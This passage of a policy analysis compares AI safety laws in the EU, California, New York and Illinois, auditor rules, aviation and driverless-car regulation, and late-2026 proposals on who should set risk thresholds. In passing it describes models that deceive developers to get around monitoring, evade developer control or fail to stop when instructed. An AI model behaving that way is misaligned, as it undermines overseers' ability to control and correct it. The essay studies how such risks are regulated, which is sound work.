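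Those cases may show where the Commission's authority ends. The Next Web reported in October that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and that some lawyers argue this covers what the agents did. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over a model that the public can use and much weaker ones over a more capable model that only the company's staff use. People harmed during a test might also struggle to get compensation, because the EU withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the Act is sufficient. According to Jahangir, scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

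### Three American states with one template

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, places its main duties on large frontier developers (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, or intend to, and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews those thresholds and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company.

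Two figures in SB 53 look like limits on risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did them, with no meaningful human oversight
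- evaded the control of its developer or user

The figures determine how severe a harm must be before the law covers it. A limit on risk would also need a probability, which SB 53 does not specify. If a developer's own assessment put the chance of such a disaster at 1 in 10 a year, SB 53 would not forbid the release unless the company's framework did. The company would have to publish a summary of the assessment, but it could do so on the day of the release.

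The definition also leaves out harm spread across separate incidents. If a faulty model delayed treatment for one patient in each of 200 hospitals and all 200 patients died, the deaths would probably not count, because they did not arise from a single incident and the model did none of the three things.

New York and Illinois have followed California closely. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York requires the same framework as California and defines catastrophic risk in the same way. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines it in almost the same words. None of the three laws sets a numerical limit on risk. They differ mainly in what the developer has to report and to whom.

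| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Statement to file before deploying a model | None | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed at least every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

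A large developer may not deploy a model in New York or Illinois without the statement, but filing it does not establish that the model is safe. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the state can identify who is responsible for the model. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, so the requirements may become more demanding.

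New York nearly adopted a legal test for deployment. A bill its legislature passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that text with the Californian template. "Unreasonable" is vague, and courts would have needed years to define it, but the original text would have let them decide that a release was too dangerous even if the company's framework allowed it.

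New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one from a developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, does not report an incident or departs from its own framework. California's Attorney General also enforces a civil penalty under that state's law (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million penalty is 0.03% of that revenue.

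This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. A company that promises to withhold any model that answers more than 1 dangerous question in 1,000 is much easier to catch breaking its promise than one that promises a "strong argument" that its model is safe. The laws partly offset this by requiring a developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The public can therefore see a company weaken its rules, but the state cannot reject the change.

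Incident reporting has a similar weakness. These laws don't require AI developers to report most near misses, although aviation investigators learn a great deal from theirs. A critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, and this would probably not qualify because nobody is known to have come to harm.

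*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a large group of writers for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the general approach. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by trusting companies to design their own risk management and letting public bodies verify their claims. This is a fair case for a first law, which is how the report treats SB 53. But much of the system for verifying companies' claims still has to be built, even though the law already trusts them to manage their own risks.

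The three state laws place no comparable duties on deployers. They use "deploy" to mean making a model available to others, which is what the developer does. Other laws determine the responsibilities of a hospital or shop that uses the model.

### Auditors, and what they may judge

Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

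The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, but not whether that framework is strict enough. If a company's framework allows it to release a model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the company follows all its procedures, the auditor should find that it complied. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR went further and assessed whether the company's conclusion about risk was right. An Illinois audit could still have exposed something like the gap in the biology classifiers, provided the developer had promised in its framework to run them on all traffic.

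California has done the opposite, regulating auditors without requiring an audit of advanced models. It enacted two laws on the subject in September 2026. The first (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) creates a category of "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI. California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognition, and the procedures for suspending or ending it, by 1 January 2028. An applicant proposes its own tests and methods, and the agency considers whether it has enough expertise and independence.

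*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement of the law from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, confirms that the scheme is voluntary. Companies do not have to hire one of these organisations before developing or deploying a model. If someone later sues over harm, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but does not settle the case.

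Earlier drafts went much further. One would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against injury claims, and another would have had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. It is good that these provisions were dropped, because they would have rewarded developers for finding a lenient certifier. A more useful idea was also dropped. In the version described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a state commission would have written safety standards, including criteria for whether a system's risk was appropriate given its purpose, the people it affected, and the likelihood and severity of harm. A public body would then have decided, at least in part, how much risk was tolerable. Under the enacted law, the state sets standards for auditors but not for the systems they audit.

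The other new law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out these audits. They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit in the previous 12 months. Their reports must describe the limits of the audit, including any important evidence or access they did not get. This last rule is valuable because it lets readers see whether a clean result came from an auditor who never saw the relevant system.

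The independence rules have a gap. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to join the company soon afterwards has a reason to be lenient.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

American aviation law requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's guidance defines as one in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer cannot change this limit, but it may propose its own method of showing that a design meets the requirement. The FAA must accept the method, and then the results, before it certifies the design.

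A public limit protects people only if the regulator can check the evidence. The FAA delegates part of this checking to the manufacturer's employees, and with the Boeing 737 MAX it delegated more than it could oversee. In 2019 an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA knew too little about the aircraft's new flight control software to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Two crashes killed 346 people before regulators grounded the aircraft. A regulator of AI models would face a worse version of this problem, because developers employ most of the people who understand the models.

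California's system for driverless cars falls between aviation and the laws on AI models. The state sets no maximum crash rate. Under rules it adopted in 2018, a company that wants to deploy driverless cars must describe their operational domain, supply test results and certify that it is satisfied the cars are safe there. The state then decides whether to grant a permit, which it can later suspend or restrict.

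It used that power on 11 November 2026 to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

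Waymo's strong crash record was little help in judging freeway safety, because the comparison with human drivers left out freeways. The state let the company continue on city streets, which the comparison did cover. The restriction therefore removed the part of the operational domain where the evidence was weakest, before anyone was hurt. It also caused relatively little inconvenience, because passengers could take a slower route or a car with a driver.

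No official in California, New York or Illinois can do the same to a language model under the three state laws. If a model repeatedly failed to stop when instructed but injured nobody, the states could read the developer's reports and fine the developer for breaking its own framework, but they could not order it to keep the model out of hospitals or power stations until it had fixed the fault. The European Commission can restrict a general-purpose model, and proposals before Congress would give the federal government some power to block one.

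### Whether any law requires proof or monitoring

None of these AI laws requires formal verification. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest. Its examples of safeguards include techniques that provide quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour with high assurance, as well as monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. A signatory must choose suitable safeguards but may leave out either of these.

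The AI Act explicitly requires monitoring for high-risk systems. The deployer must monitor the system's operation, and the developer must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The Act also requires systems to log events automatically and to let a person bring them to a halt in a safe state. A hospital could meet these duties with staff who read logs and can press a stop button, without a runtime monitor that blocks a bad decision before it reaches a patient.

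The state laws mention monitoring chiefly in their definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. They do not expressly require developers to have a monitor, and a developer without one is less likely to notice the deception. The reporting deadline starts to run only when the developer discovers the incident or learns enough to believe that one has occurred, so a developer that looks less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

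The best techniques change faster than legislators can amend a law, which is a good argument against naming them in one. Aviation regulators accept this argument. Under DO-333, a supplement to the industry's software standard, they allow formal proof to replace some software tests but don't require it. They can be flexible about methods because they have fixed the result that the methods must achieve. The three American state laws fix neither the methods nor the result, so a developer can comply with all of them without a proof, a runtime monitor or a stated limit on risk, unless it committed to these in its framework.

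## Who should set the threshold

Under most current laws, the developer of an AI model decides how much risk is acceptable. The deployer, a regulator, an independent verifier or a court could decide instead. Each has knowledge or authority that the developer lacks, but each could also get the decision badly wrong.

### Developers and deployers

Developers know their models best. Their staff can repeat a failed test overnight and see results the company never publishes. An outsider without that knowledge might set a limit that no test can measure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) gives this expertise as a reason for letting companies design their own risk management.

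But a developer profits from a release, while most of the possible harm falls on other people. Suppose a release would earn $1 billion and carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost society $5 trillion. The expected harm to society is $5 billion, which outweighs the earnings. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion and the release looks profitable. This can happen even if everyone at the company is honest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, although he runs Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees and concludes that people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

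Deployers know what happens after the model answers. A hospital knows that one nurse covers a ward at night, and a pharmacy knows that a misread label could kill someone. The developer may know neither, so it can't set a single threshold that suits every use.

A deployer usually can't inspect the model, though. The refund shop sees its agent's replies and actions, but not the training data or the supplier's unpublished test results. It also has its own conflict of interest, since it saves on wages while its customers lose money when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. So it makes sense to let deployers set stricter limits than the public ones, but not looser ones.

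### Regulators, and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator can set the threshold on behalf of people who never chose to use the system. It answers to elected politicians, and people who dislike its decision can challenge it in public. It can also impose the same threshold on every company, so a careful developer doesn't lose customers to a careless one.

The usual objections to governments setting the threshold are that they are slow and short of experts. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to greet another tree. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a more specific problem in a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. If CAISI had the staff to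 examine 10 models in time and companies submitted 15, the other five could be released unexamined.

A regulator without enough experts may let the company's own employees judge the evidence, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

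The FAA had fixed the permitted failure rates long before, but the rate that applied to MCAS depended on how severe a failure would be. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation, so for normal flight they rated it a major failure rather than a catastrophic one. That made the permitted failure rate 10,000 times higher. Because of that rating, the rule against catastrophic single failures also did not stop Boeing from relying on one sensor.

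During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far one MCAS activation could move the horizontal tail, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA certification engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about the change. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight. The pilots, who were dealing with several other warnings, lost control, and 189 people died. FAA staff then estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

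Reviewers agreed that oversight had failed, but not that delegation itself was a mistake. The international panel that found the FAA unable to assess MCAS independently also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did the agency's checking. In 2020, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Earlier that year, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary had concluded that the delegation system was sound and should continue, with improvements. Congress kept the system but now requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work and to check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating the assessment of a critical system.

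The one-in-a-billion limit was strict and public, and Boeing couldn't change it. It still didn't protect the passengers, because Boeing chose the assumption that determined whether the limit applied. An AI developer could do the same by deciding that its model falls just short of a capability threshold. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, and its own staff had produced an alarming estimate, but it waited. A regulator needs to decide beforehand what evidence will make it act.

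A regulator can also act without stating any threshold. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of advanced models on criteria it had not specified. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said in November that the administration left regulation to the companies. Both accounts could be partly right if officials press companies case by case without general rules. Developers then can't prepare the right evidence, and the public can't tell whether officials have stopped a dangerous model or helped a competitor.

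### Independent verifiers and courts

Independent verifiers can supply some of the skill that regulators lack. A group that tests models from several companies may recognise a fault that each company has seen only once. It can also pay its staff more than a government can.

The danger is that verifiers will compete for business by being lenient. Even honest ones can let through too many models if the developer chooses among them. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing any one verifier's review, and the developer can quietly try five. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one verifier passes it is

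1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A regulator could prevent this by assigning the verifier and publishing every review, including those the developer abandoned. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry.

However, government assessors would come from the same small group of experts. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but a reviewer who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to offend it.

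Courts decide after the harm whether the company took reasonable care. In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a $50,000 safeguard would have removed a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 million loss, its expected benefit was $100,000 and the company should have installed it. Courts can also hear from injured people and make companies hand over documents, and unlike a legislature, they don't have to foresee every danger.

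This works reasonably well for a wrongly refused refund, but badly if the injured people can't show which model caused the harm or if the damage exceeds the company's assets. A ruling after an irreversible catastrophe can't help the people who died in it.

Courts should therefore supplement rules made in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI laws should leave existing liability intact, and that a company should not escape it just by complying with those laws. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

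### Dividing the decision

Setting a threshold involves at least six different jobs, and nobody is well placed to do them all.

A public authority should decide how much harm is tolerable, as Levy and Perl also propose, unless the harm falls only on whoever is deciding. The authority should first hear from the people at risk. According to the OECD's account of the AI Action Summit discussion, participants thought every threshold involves many value judgements, which a precise probability can conceal. People reasonably disagree about whether a legislature, an agency or a panel should make those judgements, and whether one country may make them for others.

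Someone has to turn the tolerable harm into technical requirements that engineers can test. Developers need to help because they know what their tests can measure, but the regulator should approve any assumption that moves a system to a laxer limit, such as Boeing's assumption about pilots. The main disagreement is over how detailed the rules should be, since detailed rules are easier to enforce but may be out of date within months. The summit participants also warned against using one standard for every danger, because there is a long record of cybercrime but not of the risks from autonomous AI.

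The developer should produce evidence about the model, and the deployer should produce evidence about its use. They have the access to do this, and they should pay for it because they benefit from the deployment. Outsiders should still run some tests that the developer hasn't seen, since a developer can tune its model to pass a test it knows.

Someone the developer can't choose or dismiss should decide whether the evidence is sufficient. It is less clear whether that person should be a civil servant or an accredited private verifier. Either would deserve less confidence if the developer could keep important evidence from the public, as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

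The deployer knows its customers and staff, so it should set the detailed limits for each use, such as the largest refund an AI agent may pay. For dangerous uses, a regulator may need to set some of these limits too, as California does when it restricts where driverless cars may go.

More than one party should be able to withdraw a system from use. Suppose the developer, the deployer and the regulator would each overlook one dangerous fault in five. If they overlooked faults independently, all three would miss only 1 in 125. In practice, they may all rely on the developer's reports and miss the same faults, so the regulator needs its own source of information. The hardest dispute is over false alarms, because shutting down a model that hospitals depend on can also kill people. A fallback therefore needs to be in place when a system is ordered to stop.

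### What experts prefer

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how experts from government, business, universities and civil society rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers were from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
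|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together, for example with governments setting outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, but governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

The strongest result is that participants rejected company control. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest in the survey. Participants preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) and companies (0.79) for checking whether a system has crossed a threshold.

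The support for panels is harder to interpret because the question covered every kind of threshold. Participants may have wanted a panel to choose an acceptable number of deaths, a test score or both. A panel can bring in people whom officials would overlook, but if 12 organisations share a decision, the public may not know whom to hold responsible. It would be better for a panel to advise in public and for an authority to decide and give its reasons.

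Participants were less keen on input from the general public (0.66) than from academics (1.43), and some worried that the public lacks technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to ask the public to design a test for biological weapons, but it doesn't justify excluding people from deciding how much harm is tolerable, because a patient doesn't have to understand neural networks to have a view on how many emergencies a triage system may miss.

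Private-sector participants differed from the others on some questions. They agreed less strongly that a company should notify an independent public body if a model crosses a capability threshold (an average of 0.50, compared with 1.33). They were neutral on basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), which the others supported (0.70). Only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

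Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, and most invitations came through the OECD's own network of AI experts. People reached this way may favour consultation more than others do. They answered in September and October 2024, before most of the incidents that led to the 2026 proposals.

The summit discussion included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, civil society groups and the EU AI Office. They called for governments, developers, academics and the public to keep working together on thresholds, and warned against groupthink. Developers' frameworks concentrate on much the same dangers, mainly weapons, hacking and autonomy, so a process that starts from them could miss dangers that all the companies have overlooked.

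### The refund agent and a frontier model

The same six jobs go to different people depending on who could be harmed and how badly.

| Job | Refund agent | Frontier model that could help with mass harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | The owners for the shop's own losses, within consumer law for harm to customers | A legislature or an agency it empowers, with other governments where the harm could cross borders |
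| Technical requirements | The shop's engineers and lawyers | The regulator, with developers and outside scientists |
| Evidence | The shop, with the supplier's record of updates | The developer, plus secret tests by outsiders |
| Judgement | A manager outside the team that runs the agent | A government body, or a verifier it assigns |
| Limits in each use | The shop | Each deployer, and for use inside the company, the developer under outside supervision |
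| Withdrawal | The shop at once, or the regulator if the shop refuses | The developer at once, or the regulator by order |

A regulator would waste effort by approving every refund agent, because most mistakes are small and reversible, and customers notice when they don't get their money. The regulator can instead use complaints to find shops whose agents refuse too many refunds, and examine those shops.

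The frontier model needs public approval beforehand, because its victims may never have used it and no one can reverse the harm. Yet an authority can't just set a probability and ask the developer to prove that the model meets it, because risk estimates based on reasonable guesses about such a model differed by a factor of 100 million. Participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey thought risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22), but they were neutral (0.00) on a strict ban on deploying systems above the threshold, mainly because the estimates are so unreliable. The authority could instead approve a condition that people can check, such as skilled testers getting no meaningful help with a weapon, and explain publicly why it considers that condition strict enough.

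Setting the threshold is especially difficult when a company deploys a model internally, because the developer is also the deployer and no customer sees what the model does. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

### Three proposals from late 2026

None of these proposals was law by early December 2026. They differ most in who would set and enforce the limit.

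| | California's recommendations | Amodei's plan | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | The state | The federal government, by law | Developers, who each adopt common limits |
| What it limits | Unsafe development and deployment, and possibly AI that designs its own successors | Risky training, and the speed at which AI can improve itself | Ability, measured partly by how well a model predicts text |
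| Who judges the evidence | Independent testers | Outside testers, and evaluators working inside companies | Mainly the developers |
| Who can stop a model | The state in an emergency | The government, for risky training | Each developer, by keeping its promise |

#### California: the state sets the standards

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November that would have the state, not companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. Independent testers would check models during training and development as well as at deployment. Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

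The governor has changed his mind about the shutdown power. He vetoed a bill with a similar "kill switch" in 2024, as Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

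Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to dividing the work sensibly, because it takes both standard-setting and the final judgement away from the developer. California also has unusual leverage, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

If the standards only require each company to keep risk "acceptable", the company will still decide how much harm is tolerable. The state will also need people who can tell a real emergency from a frightening but harmless test result, and it would be sensible to hire them before it needs to use the switch. The state can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, and a cap in one state would do little about developers in China.

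#### Amodei: federal law, and the charge of regulatory capture

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a means of pacing the most advanced AI. The speed limits might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that companies can build it safely.

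His position has changed quickly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had called for mandatory tests for biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. The November plan would also limit how fast companies go.

According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The worry is reasonable because complying with a law can burden smaller companies more. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion and 4% for one with $500 million. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed that call, which suggests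 that it wasn't aimed at their companies, but established companies can also benefit together from rules that keep newcomers out.

Parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-interest. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted to protect itself would more likely ask for the opposite. Evaluators inside the company would also see things it would prefer to keep private.

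Amodei's motives matter less than the text of the law, because even a sincere proposal can favour its proposer. Legislators should check whether developers could choose their own evaluators, whether small companies with harmless models would have to comply, and whether the public authority could set a stricter limit than the industry wants. On the last point, Mowshowitz complains that the standard Anthropic presents as an example for others is "woefully inadequate".

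#### OpenAI: a limit based on text prediction

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

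loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose the model gives the correct tokens at three successive positions probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would have to set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity has some advantages over the computing-power thresholds in current laws. A developer with a better training method can build a stronger model with the same computing power, and perplexity would reflect the improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers it a much better guide than computing power for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right one. OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures, even though competitors can use them to see how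 its models compare with theirs.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures in reply and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to solve scientific problems and write code. A cap would therefore push developers to do more reinforcement learning. They could also appear to comply by making their models predict the test text badly, which is much easier than making them predict it well.

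Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models with downloadable weights, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall. If that were also true of the leading companies' models, a year under the cap would yield roughly six months of ordinary progress, with a plausible range of four to nine. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, because developers would put more effort into the methods the cap still allowed.

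In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) dismisses the plan as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh if developers do stop at each limit until they have better safeguards. But the limits don't specify how much harm is tolerable. In the version Kaplan describes, each company promises not to go further until its ability to understand and monitor its AI has reached a milestone. If the company also decides when it has reached the milestone, it is again judging its own evidence, however precise the measure. A shared perplexity limit would be more useful as a trigger for outside review, with a regulator deciding whether the developer may continue.
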